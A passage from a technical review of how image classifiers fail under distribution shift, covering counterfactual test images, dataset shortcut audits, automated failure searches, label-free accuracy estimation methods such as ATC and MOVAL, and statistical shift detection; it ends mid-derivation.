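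Rendering an object under different settings, such as viewpoint and lighting, shows how a model's accuracy changes with each one. If a model recognises a chair from the front at noon and at dusk, but not from above in either light, the viewpoint is the likely cause of the failure. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this comparison, because pictures taken from above also tend to differ in room, camera and distance. Using rendered images, Leclerc and colleagues found that the liquid inside a mug could change how an ImageNet model classified the mug.

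Testing ten poses, ten kinds of lighting and ten backgrounds takes about 30 rendered images if only one setting varies at a time, compared with 1,000 for every combination. However, the smaller test can miss interactions between settings. A model may recognise a car from behind by day and from the front at night, yet fail on a car from behind at night.

The rendered images must also resemble photographs closely enough for the model to make similar predictions on both. Leclerc and colleagues checked this by placing real objects in a room, photographing them in positions that matched the renders, and comparing the model's predictions on the two sets of images. The predictions mostly agreed. A team with other objects or a different camera would need to repeat the check. Rendering also leaves out anything that nobody thought to include, such as the metal tokens in the corners of the X-rays.

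### Generated counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a copy of a photograph with one thing changed, such as a dog on snow instead of grass. Image generators can produce such copies without a 3D model. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *LANCE*:

1. A captioning model describes a labelled test photograph, for example as "a dog lying on grass".
2. A language model changes one part of the caption, such as the background, the weather or an adjective, and leaves the labelled object alone.
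3. An image generator edits the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest as similar as possible.
4. The classifier under test predicts the class of both versions.

Repeating these steps for many photographs shows which kinds of change most often lower the classifier's confidence or alter its prediction.

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes a method that starts from a class name and needs no photographs. The method generates many images of the class, collects those that the classifier gets wrong, groups similar ones and uses a captioning model to describe each group. It then generates new images from each description and measures the error rate again, to check that the original errors were not due to chance. If the classifier gets 2% of all generated images of a class wrong,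 but 30% of the new images that match a description, the description identifies a repeatable weakness.

Both methods can count the generator's mistakes as the classifier's errors. An edit that adds snow may also turn a husky into a wolf, which changes the correct label. In a medical image, an edit meant to imitate another scanner could erase a small tumour. If one edit in ten changes the correct label, up to ten percentage points of the apparent loss in accuracy may be correct predictions counted as errors. Prabhu and colleagues filtered out unsuitable edits automatically and asked people to judge whether the results looked realistic and still showed the labelled object. For medical images, specialists would need to make that judgement.

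The edit may also leave artefacts, such as smeared texture or unnatural edges, that cause classification errors. Regenerating each photograph with its caption unchanged is one way to separate their effect. If accuracy is 90% on the originals, 86% on the regenerated copies and 70% on the copies with snow, then regeneration alone accounts for four points of the loss and the edit to snow accounts for the other 16. Artefacts may still cause some of those 16, because a larger edit usually leaves more of them.

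### Auditing the training data for shortcuts

A team can also look for possible failures before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that searches a dataset for attributes that could become shortcuts. The method has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). G-AUDIT needs the images, their labels and a record of attributes such as the patient's age, the clinic or the year. It computes utility and detectability scores for each attribute.

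Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it before the attribute A is known, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the result for chance. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of skin photographs, and 63% of those from one clinic and 37% of those from the other show a malignant lesion. Overall, half are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty to 0.95 bits, which gives a utility of about 0.05. Even at this low utility, a model that recognised only the clinic would be right 63% of the time.

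Detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the image alone. The method trains a network to predict the attribute, tests it on held-out images, and calculates how much the predictions reveal about the true values. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, a network could predict age partly by detecting cancer. To prevent this, the method trains separate networks on malignant and benign images.

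An attribute is a likely shortcut when both numbers are high. Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions. They excluded images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
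| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width stand out, although none of them is related to cancer. The networks could infer the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size. These attributes probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. ICT Health describes a dataset of skin images from two clinics in which one clinic treated mainly high-risk patients, the clinics used different cameras, and one of them often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer, which could make its predictions less reliable on smartphone photographs.

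Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried almost no information about the label, so it ranks low as a shortcut. A model can still be less accurate for skin colours with few training images, and a team has to measure that separately.

Drenkow and colleagues estimate how much harm a shortcut could do by adding an artificial one. They insert an easily visible mark into the training images and vary how often it matches the label, which sets its utility. They train a model at each level of utility and test it twice, once with the mark related to the label as in training and once with that relation completely reversed. For marks with about the same utility as year, height and width, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the reversed test.

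A drop of that size would lower an AUC from 0.90 to 0.70, but it is an approximate worst case. The mark is easier to detect than the real attributes, and a new clinic would rarely reverse an association completely. The experiment adds one shortcut at a time, but a real image may contain several.

Some evidence suggests that such audits find shortcuts that models go on to use. *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes an earlier method based on the same two measures. It reports that, in experiments with hundreds of trained models, the method reliably found nearly invisible artefacts that biased models. However, an audit can rank only recorded attributes. If nobody recorded which photographs contain rulers, the audit can at best flag the clinic or camera associated with them. An expert also needs to judge the results, because a genuine sign of disease, such as lesion diameter, can score highly on both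 measures.

### Automated searches for blind spots

Vision-language models answer free-form questions, so a tester must choose both the images and the questions. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one such model to find questions that another gets wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward.

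The questioner writes questions about an image and the model under test answers them. A third model checks whether each question is valid and whether the answer is right. The reward can be written as:

reward = a × (new meaning + new wording) × valid × wrong − b × invalid

"Valid", "wrong" and "invalid" are each 1 or 0, and a and b are fixed weights. The questioner gets a reward only for a valid question that the other model answers wrongly, and the reward is larger if the question differs from earlier ones. An invalid question reduces its reward.

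Jain and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The model answered 32.2% of the questioner's valid questions incorrectly before the questioner was trained, and 47.6% afterward. The questions also became more demanding. One asked about a traffic light that the model had to locate relative to both a train and a stop sign. All three models they tested, which had three to eight billion parameters, had difficulty reading signs and logos. Difficulty spotting small differences largely disappeared in the newest and largest model.

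These percentages depend heavily on how the search is done. Without the rewards for variety, the failure rate for the same model rose to 66.7%, because the questioner kept repeating a few kinds of question that made the model fail. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a user would get a wrong answer.

Individual findings also need checking. Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as an independent judge, and it agreed with people 75% of the time about whether an answer was wrong. The experiment used ordinary photographs, so it found weaknesses on familiar kinds of images. To learn about a new setting, a team would have to run the search on images that resemble it.

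### Do simulated shifts predict natural ones?

Choosing a model by its score on simulated shifts makes sense only if that score helps predict performance on natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as noise and blur. Others used newly collected images from datasets such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places.

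Because models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on both artificial and natural shifts, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts. Models with effective robustness to artificial shifts often had little or none to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but even that left most of the accuracy gap.

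Later work found that robustness to simulated shifts carried over to natural shifts when the two were alike. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reported that methods which help with artificial blur can also help with real blurry photographs, but did not help with some other changes, such as photographs from a different part of the world. *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found a similar pattern among artificial corruptions, where altering the training images helped most when the alterations resembled the corruptions in the test.

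Web-trained models do better than older models on both artificial and natural test sets. This may be because gains on one transfer to the other or, as Li and colleagues point out, because the training data already contain images like those in the tests. The best models also do well on the six LAION-C distortions, which they are unlikely to have met in training, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence of real progress with unexpected images. But every LAION-C image is an altered ImageNet photograph, so the result doesn't show that the same models would keep their accuracy at a new hospital. Sui and colleagues apply only one corruption at a time, and note that mixed or naturally occurring damage may be closer to some real uses.

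A simulated test is therefore most informative when it imitates a change the team has reason to expect. A hospital that is about to lower its X-ray dose will learn more from adding noise that matches the new setting than from an average over many unrelated corruptions. ModelAuditor automates the choice of simulation by having language models debate which shifts to apply.

### From a weakness to a forecast

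Even a realistic test isn't enough to forecast the loss, which also depends on the mix of images, as in the scanner example. If a model is 30 points less accurate on blurred images and the source has almost none, its accuracy falls by about 0.6 points when 2% of target images are blurred and by about 12 points when 40% are. A test with simulated blur can measure the 30-point difference, but not the share of target images that will be blurred. The forecast also assumes that real blur is as harmful as simulated blur and that nothing else changes.

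If a model fails a test on valid images, it has the weakness being tested. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the changes that someone thought to simulate, at the strengths they chose. The X-ray model could have passed every test for noise and blur and still relied on the metal tokens.

The team can act on a weakness without knowing how much it will reduce accuracy. If the model handles blur poorly, the team can add blurred images to the training set or ask staff to retake blurred scans. If an audit identifies the camera as a problem, the team can balance the training data across cameras and record which camera took each image during deployment. Once unlabelled target images arrive, the team can measure what share are blurred or come from an unfamiliar camera.

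## Can accuracy be estimated from unlabelled images?

A team can estimate its model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled images collected there, sometimes to within two or three percentage points. The estimates are usually good for artificially damaged photographs but less reliable for natural shifts, where they are off by 10 to 20 points on average in some tests below. The team can't tell from the unlabelled images alone which case it is in.

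In label-free accuracy estimation, a team estimates the share of unlabelled target images that a trained model classifies correctly. The team leaves the model unchanged and can also use labelled source images that it kept out of training.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Take a model that reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a certain shadow. The source contains 200 X-rays. Of the 100 patients with pneumonia, 90 have the shadow, and of the 100 without pneumonia, 30 have it. The model is right about 90 + 70 = 160 patients, or 80%. At the target hospital, 36 of 100 X-rays show the shadow. Two explanations fit:

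- **Covariate shift:** X-rays with the shadow have become rarer, but the shadow means the same as before. As in the source, 75% of patients with the shadow have pneumonia and 87.5% of those without the shadow are free of it. The model is right about 27 + 56 = 83 patients.
- **Label shift:** Pneumonia has become rarer but looks the same. If 10 of the 100 patients have it, 9 of them show the shadow, as do 27 of the other 90, which makes 36. The model is right about 9 + 63 = 72 patients.

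The images are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only these images and the source data gives the same answer. That answer must be wrong in at least one case.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with perfect knowledge of the source and unlimited target images, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without an assumption that leaves only one possible P(Y|X) for the target. If two remain possible, a classifier that favours labels more probable under one than under the other has a different accuracy under each. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

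Concept shift can occur without any change in the images. If a hospital adopts a stricter rule for labelling pneumonia but its patients stay the same, the model's outputs and every estimate below will also stay the same, even though the model's accuracy may change.

### Reweighting the source images

Importance weighting uses the labelled source images but counts each one more or less heavily, so that together they resemble the target:

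estimated accuracy = average over source images of (weight × 1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Under covariate shift, the weight is P(X) in the target divided by P(X) in the source. In the example, the shadow appears in 60% of source images and 36% of target images, so images with it get a weight of 0.6 and the others get 1.6. The estimated target accuracy is 0.6 × 90/200 + 1.6 × 70/200 = 83%.

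Under label shift, an image's weight is the frequency of its class in the target data divided by its frequency in the labelled data. The team can find the target frequency without labels. If a share q of the patients have pneumonia, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) of the X-rays show the shadow. The observed share is 0.36, so q = 10%. Pneumonia images therefore get a weight of 0.2 and the others 1.8, and the estimated accuracy is 0.2 × 90/200 + 1.8 × 70/200 = 72%. The team must decide for itself which set of weights to use.

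Real images differ in many more ways than a single shadow, so the ratio is hard to estimate for whole images. Garg and colleagues tested a version that instead groups images by the model's confidence. It assumes that predictions made with a given confidence are equally accurate in source and target. No version can help with a kind of image that is absent from the source, because there are no source examples of it to reweight.

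### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on the target images. It is correct if the model is calibrated there. The difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for miscalibration seen on the source:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

A model with 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on the source is overconfident by five points. If its average confidence on the target is 88%, DoC estimates its target accuracy as 90 − (95 − 88) = 83%. This assumes that the model is still overconfident by five points on the target. Overconfidence often grows under a shift, which makes the estimate too high.

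Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts confident predictions. Here is how it works with ten images from each setting:

1. The model is right on 8 of the 10 source images. Its confidences, in per cent, are 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 86, 81, 70 and 60.
2. The team chooses a threshold that leaves as many source images below it as the model got wrong. Here that is two, so a threshold of 75% works.
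3. On the ten target images the confidences are 98, 96, 92, 88, 83, 79, 72, 66, 58 and 51. Four fall below 75%.
4. The estimated target accuracy is the share above the threshold, 60%.

The two source images below the threshold don't have to be the two that the model got wrong. Perhaps the model was wrong at 95% and at 60%, and right at 70%. One wrong prediction above the threshold then balances one right prediction below it. In general:

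true accuracy = share above the threshold − wrong predictions above it + right predictions below it

ATC is therefore exact when the last two terms cancel. The threshold makes them cancel on the source, and the method assumes they also cancel on the target.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on several collections, including BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader ones so that the target can contain subtypes absent from training. A network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. They first adjusted the confidences by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number, chosen on source images, before converting them to probabilities. The table gives the average absolute error, which is the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points.

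| Shift | Importance weighting | DoC | Disagreement of two runs | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.50 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.12 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 |
| FMoW satellite images | 4.31 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.70 |
| BREEDS animals, same subtypes | 11.05 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 3.95 |
| BREEDS animals, new subtypes | 26.96 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 |
| BREEDS objects, new subtypes | 31.53 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 20.12 |

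ATC had the smallest error in every row, but new subtypes raised its error to between 14 and 20 points. Labelled examples of other shifts helped only partly. On the BREEDS animals, Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating DoC's estimates to true accuracy on shifts with familiar subtypes, then applied it to new subtypes. This reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC's error in that comparison was 10.22 points without such fitting.

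### Confident errors from shortcuts

In another version of the ten-image example, the model relies on the metal token from the X-ray study. At the new hospital, the token no longer goes with pneumonia. Three of the six images above the threshold show the token, and the model is wrong about all three but right about the other three. It is also right about one of the four images below the threshold. Its true accuracy is therefore (3 + 1)/10, or 40%, while ATC still estimates 60%.

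Shortcuts don't always have this effect. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model with one feature that always determines the class and one shortcut that usually indicates the same class. The shift changes only how often the shortcut is wrong. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of source images, and the classifier misclassifies 40% of those and no others, for a total error of 4%. In their model, 40% of the images with a wrong shortcut and none of the others fall below the ATC threshold. If the shortcut is wrong on half the target images, the true error and the ATC estimate both rise to 20%.

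The estimate stays exact because the images within each group don't change. But if the strongest values of the genuine feature disappear in the target, ATC overestimates accuracy. Using a single threshold also assumes that a given confidence is equally reliable for every class. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) plotted a network's raw scores on the Waterbirds photographs. Errors continued well into the high-confidence range for one class but soon disappeared for the other.

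ALSA replaces the threshold with a map of the raw scores. It learns from labelled source images which regions of the map contain mostly right or mostly wrong predictions, then assigns each target image a probability that its prediction is right. The average of these probabilities is the accuracy estimate. An image far from every known region gets the probability of a random guess, such as 10% with ten classes.

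Using more detail about the scores, as ALSA does, helps on some shifts and hurts on others. On Waterbirds, the two versions of ALSA had errors of 0.32 and 0.54 points, compared with 1.55 for ATC. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their errors were 5.09 and 4.18, compared with 2.28 for ATC. The two versions can also differ greatly from each other, with errors of 0.61 and 4.19 on CIFAR-10.2.

### Disagreement between training runs

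Another method trains the same network twice with different random seeds and estimates its error as the share of target images on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 18% of the images, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Unlike agreement-on-the-line, which first fits a line through many pairs of models, this method uses the disagreement rate directly. It assumes that the runs, taken together, are calibrated on the target. A shortcut that both runs share makes the accuracy estimate too high.

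Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, seek an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. The reasoning starts from an identity:

target error = source error + (target error − source error)

An error is a disagreement between the model and the right labels. The term in brackets therefore measures how much more the right labels disagree with the model on the target than on the source. Nobody knows those labels, but a team can train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it on target images as often as possible. If the critic produces at least as large a difference as the right labels do, then:

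target error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement on the target − critic's disagreement on the source)

If a model has 8% error on source images, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 27% of target images, its target error is at most 8 + (27 − 3) = 32%, so its target accuracy is at least 68%. Both bounds need an allowance for the limited number of images. The title includes "almost" because the team can't verify the condition on the critic. For example, the target labels could follow a new rule that differs from the model's predictions in ways the critic didn't find.

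### How the predictions spread over the classes

Under a shift, a model may begin to assign most images to a few classes. Average confidence does not reveal this if the model's confidence stays high. Confidence optimal transport (COT) accounts for how predictions are spread across classes. It assumes that each class is as frequent in the target data as in the source data, and assigns a class to every target image so that the frequencies match. Among the possible assignments, it chooses the one that gives the highest average model probability for the assigned classes. That average is the estimated accuracy.

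For example, suppose half the source images show cats and half show dogs. On four target images, the model gives "cat" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, so it predicts three cats and one dog with an average confidence of 75%. COT must assign two cats and two dogs to match the source proportions. The best assignment labels the third image a dog, although the model gives that label a probability of only 30%. The estimated accuracy is therefore (90 + 80 + 30 + 60)/4 = 65%. A variant called COTT adds a threshold. Both methods are misleading if cats are more common in the target images than in the source images.

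The nuclear norm combines confidence and spread in a single score. It starts from a table with one row per image, one column per class and the model's probabilities in the cells. The score is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows vary in independent directions, divided by √(min(n, k) × n) for n images and k classes. MaNo, another recent score, takes the fourth power of each probability, averages over all cells and takes the fourth root. It also changes how the raw scores become probabilities, which makes no difference in these simple cases with four images and two classes:

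| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, two images in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 50% for each class on every image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the nuclear norm distinguishes the first two rows. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes MaNo as measuring only confidence, and the nuclear norm and COT as measuring both confidence and spread.

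To convert a nuclear norm score into an accuracy estimate, a team needs to fit a line through results from labelled test sets with known accuracy, for example corrupted copies of its source images, because a score of 0.71 does not mean 71% accuracy. Deng and colleagues tested how well such lines fit when one model is evaluated on many test sets, most of them corrupted. Across their four groups of tests, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC and 0.865 for DoC.

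The spread of predictions across classes is informative only if the team knows roughly how frequent each class should be. When Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer in the target data, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable, especially once the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. Scores that measured only spread did poorly at every level of imbalance, while average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy. This matters for camera traps and screening programmes, where most images come from a few classes.

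### Results by kind of shift

*ODP-Bench* is the broadest comparison, covering ten methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets (27 of images and two of text). For each method and dataset, it ranks the models by estimated performance and by true accuracy, then measures the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. It counts a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

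The table shows a selection. "Agreement" is the method that uses agreement between models.

| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | corruptions | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 5 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 9 |
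| DomainNet | style | 0.841 | 0.433 | 0.874 | 2 |
| iWildCam | camera location | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
| TerraInc | camera location | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| CelebA | shortcut (sex and hair colour) | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert | patient group | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

Most methods rank models well on corrupted CIFAR images, and at least some do on ImageNet-C. Earlier studies relied heavily on such tests, which made the methods look more dependable than they are. Only two methods were effective on the corrupted images of TinyImageNet-C, a smaller version of ImageNet-C. Results on natural shifts are mixed. Nine methods work on NICO++, perhaps because its backgrounds change while the relation between image and label stays nearly the same, but none works on either set of camera-trap photographs.

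The failures on CelebA, a collection of faces, occur because the models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, and the target consists only of blond men. COTT has a further problem because it assumes that the target has the source's class frequencies, but every target image belongs to the same class.

*ODP-Bench* tested single-class targets on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With only one class at a time as the target, the average correlation of five methods that don't rely on spread stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. A single-class target is therefore not enough to make these methods fail, so confident shortcut errors are the more likely reason for their poor results on CelebA.

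The results also depend on which models a study compares. On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.939 in the tests by Deng and colleagues and 0.260 in *ODP-Bench*. Deng and colleagues included many vision-language models, while *ODP-Bench* used 109 ImageNet networks from a standard software library. Many earlier studies compared only models of the same architecture, which usually gives much higher correlations. A team may therefore learn little about its own candidate models from a published correlation.

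A method can rank models perfectly and still estimate their accuracy badly. If three models have true accuracies of 70%, 60% and 50% and a method estimates 90%, 85% and 80%, the rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is at least 20 points too high. A team could use the method to choose the best of the three models, but might then deploy a model that is far less accurate than expected.

### A second opinion from a foundation model

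All the methods described so far depend on the outputs of the tested model or of closely related models, which may share its mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an outside model in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. Their method, FRAP, compares the tested model's predictions with those of CLIP or the similar model SigLIP, neither of which is trained on the task.

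CLIP scores how well an image matches each class name, but its raw scores for different classes are almost equal. FRAP first rescales them to bring CLIP's probabilities as close as possible to the tested model's over the target set. For each image, it then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. Finally, it multiplies the tested model's probability for each class by the weighted average for that class and sums the products.

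If the tested model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and CLIP gives it 80%, the weighted average is about 85% and the score is 0.78. If CLIP instead gives "dog" 80%, the average for "cat" falls to 57% and the score to 0.56. Like ATC, FRAP sets a threshold using source images, then estimates the error as the share of target images that score below it. A confident error caused by a shortcut can now score below the threshold, provided that CLIP doesn't make the same mistake.

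Over 18 groups of test images, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT and 8.45 for ATC. FRAP's lead over COTT is small compared with the variation between groups, and it had the smallest error in only six groups. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, its error was 2.14 points, compared with 11.96 for COTT, but on corrupted ImageNet photographs its error was 4.76, compared with 2.14 for COTT. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error was 12.42 points, compared with 1.96 for the much simpler DoC.

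The foundation model seems to account for only part of the improvement. When Li and colleagues replaced its output with random numbers, the average error rose to 8.10, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an error of 10.32, so CLIP is a poor substitute for annotators on these tasks. SigLIP gave 7.32 with FRAP's own rescaling but 5.65 with a fixed rescaling, which suggests nobody yet knows the best way to combine the models.

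FRAP assumes covariate shift and the same classes in source and target. It also depends on how well the foundation model handles the target images, and CLIP may handle a hospital's tissue types less well than common subjects such as cats and dogs.

### Rare classes and medical images

Accuracy is often the wrong measure for medical images. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate. Doctors also need the sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients that the model finds, and the precision, which is the share of its positive results that are correct. The F1 score combines the two. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which estimates all of these without target labels.

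MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each predicted class. Suppose a skin-lesion model predicts "benign" for 900 of 1,000 source images and is right on 98% of them. It predicts "melanoma" for the other 100 and is right on 60%, so its overall accuracy is 94.2%. If its confidence is the same for both classes, a single adjustment brings both to 94.2%. In a clinic where the model predicts melanoma for half the patients, the estimated accuracy would still be 94.2%, whereas separate adjustments would give 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79%.

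The adjusted probabilities also yield estimates for segmentation, in which a model marks every pixel that belongs to, say, a brain lesion. The expected number of correctly marked pixels is the sum of their lesion probabilities. MOVAL estimates F1 as:

F1 = 2 × (lesion probabilities summed over marked pixels) / (number of marked pixels + lesion probabilities summed over all pixels)

If the model marks 100 pixels with an average probability of 80%, and the probabilities of the unmarked pixels sum to 20, the estimated Dice score is 2 × 80/(100 + 100) = 0.8.

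MOVAL's final version averages the adjusted probabilities of three estimation methods. Li and colleagues tested it on six tasks and compared it with the best existing method for each measure. The errors are in percentage points:

| Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| Classification, F1 | 20.63 | 14.81 |
| Classification, sensitivity | 19.37 | 15.84 |
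| Classification, precision | 27.32 | 24.10 |
| Segmentation of 2D heart scans, F1 | 7.05 | 3.44 |
| Segmentation of 3D prostate and brain scans, F1 | 16.13 | 7.74 |

The improvement in segmentation is large, but estimates of sensitivity and precision in classification remain so uncertain that a clinic could hardly base a decision on them. With an error of 24 points, a model with an estimated precision of 70% might have a true precision below 50%, so most of its positive results would be false alarms.

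Of the 197 shifts in the classification tests, 190 were artificial corruptions of CIFAR and seven were real, each a collection of skin-lesion images from a different source. On those seven, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 8.3 for ordinary ATC and 20.8 for unadjusted confidence. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only seven collections. The researchers also chose different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, so a team with a new task may not know which combination will work best.

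MOVAL needs only about 60 labelled source images per class for classification, or six labelled source volumes for 3D segmentation. It addresses acquisition shift and assumes the labelling rule and the patient population stay the same. Li and colleagues describe it as an aid to monitoring that can't guarantee safe deployment. They recommend manual review or new labels when the estimate falls below the required level, when different confidence scores give conflicting estimates, or when the estimated class frequencies differ greatly from those in the source data.

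### What an average error of six or seven points means

A hospital that requires at least 85% accuracy might get an estimate of 88%. If the method's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average absolute error of 6.5 points means a standard deviation of about 8 points. The true accuracy would then be below 85% in roughly one case in three. To reduce that risk to one in twenty, the hospital would need an estimate above 98%.

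These figures may be too favourable, because the estimates can be consistently too high or too low. In the MOVAL tests, unadjusted confidence consistently overestimated performance. An average over many datasets also includes easy shifts, so a team whose images resemble those from the new hospital in Camelyon17 will probably see a larger estimation error than the average.

The error is also large compared with many of the losses teams want to detect. DINOv3 is seven points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, so an estimate that is off by six or seven points could easily show no loss. For a model with 90% accuracy, losing seven points raises the number of wrong predictions per 100 images from 10 to 17.

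A team with labelled data from several hospitals can measure the error of an accuracy estimate on its own task. It trains the model without one hospital's data, estimates accuracy on that hospital's images without using their labels, and then compares the estimate with the true accuracy. Repeating this for each hospital shows whether the method tends to overestimate accuracy and how large its errors can be. The result applies to a new hospital only if that hospital differs from the others in ways similar to how they differ from each other.

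A small random sample of labelled target images is often more informative than any of these methods. If the model's accuracy is 90%, about 15 such images are enough to estimate it with an average error of 6.5 points, and if it is 80%, about 25 are enough. This requires no assumption about the shift. Label-free estimates are most useful where labels are slow or expensive to get, for instance when the diagnosis depends on a biopsy weeks later. In those cases, a sharp fall in the estimate is a good reason to hold back the model and label some images. A steady estimate is weak evidence that the model is still accurate, because confident errors and changes in the labelling rule can leave the estimate unchanged.

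## How can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one after release?

A team needs some labelled target images to tell reliably whether a shift has lowered accuracy. About 200 are enough to measure accuracy to within five percentage points. Without labels, the team can detect that the images have changed, but many changes do no harm. A fall in the model's confidence is a more direct warning, although it misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

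### Detecting a change in the images

The usual way to detect a shift is a two-sample test. The team compares a sample of source images with a sample of target images and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, the team concludes that the distributions differ.

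Such tests have difficulty with raw images, which contain thousands of pixels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers first. The best one overall used the outputs of an ordinary classifier trained on source images:

1. The team runs the classifier on held-out source images and on target images, and records the probability it gives each class.
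2. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of probabilities. At every value from 0 to 1, it compares the shares of source and target images below that value. The test uses the largest difference between these shares.
3. Ten classes mean ten tests and ten chances of a false alarm. The team therefore reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.5%, not 5%.

Rabanser and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated shifts, such as noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The table gives the share of shifts that the method detected.

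| Target images | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Another option is to train a second network, called a domain classifier, to distinguish source images from target images. If it does better than chance on held-out images, there is a shift. With 100 target images, this method detected only 21% of all shifts, while testing the original classifier's outputs detected 47%. But the domain classifier also ranks the images by how typical they are of the target, which helps a person see what has changed.

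### Why large samples make harmless changes significant

A p-value measures the evidence for a change, not its size. With n images from each setting, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a single class reaches the 5% level when the largest difference is about:

1.36 × √(2/n)

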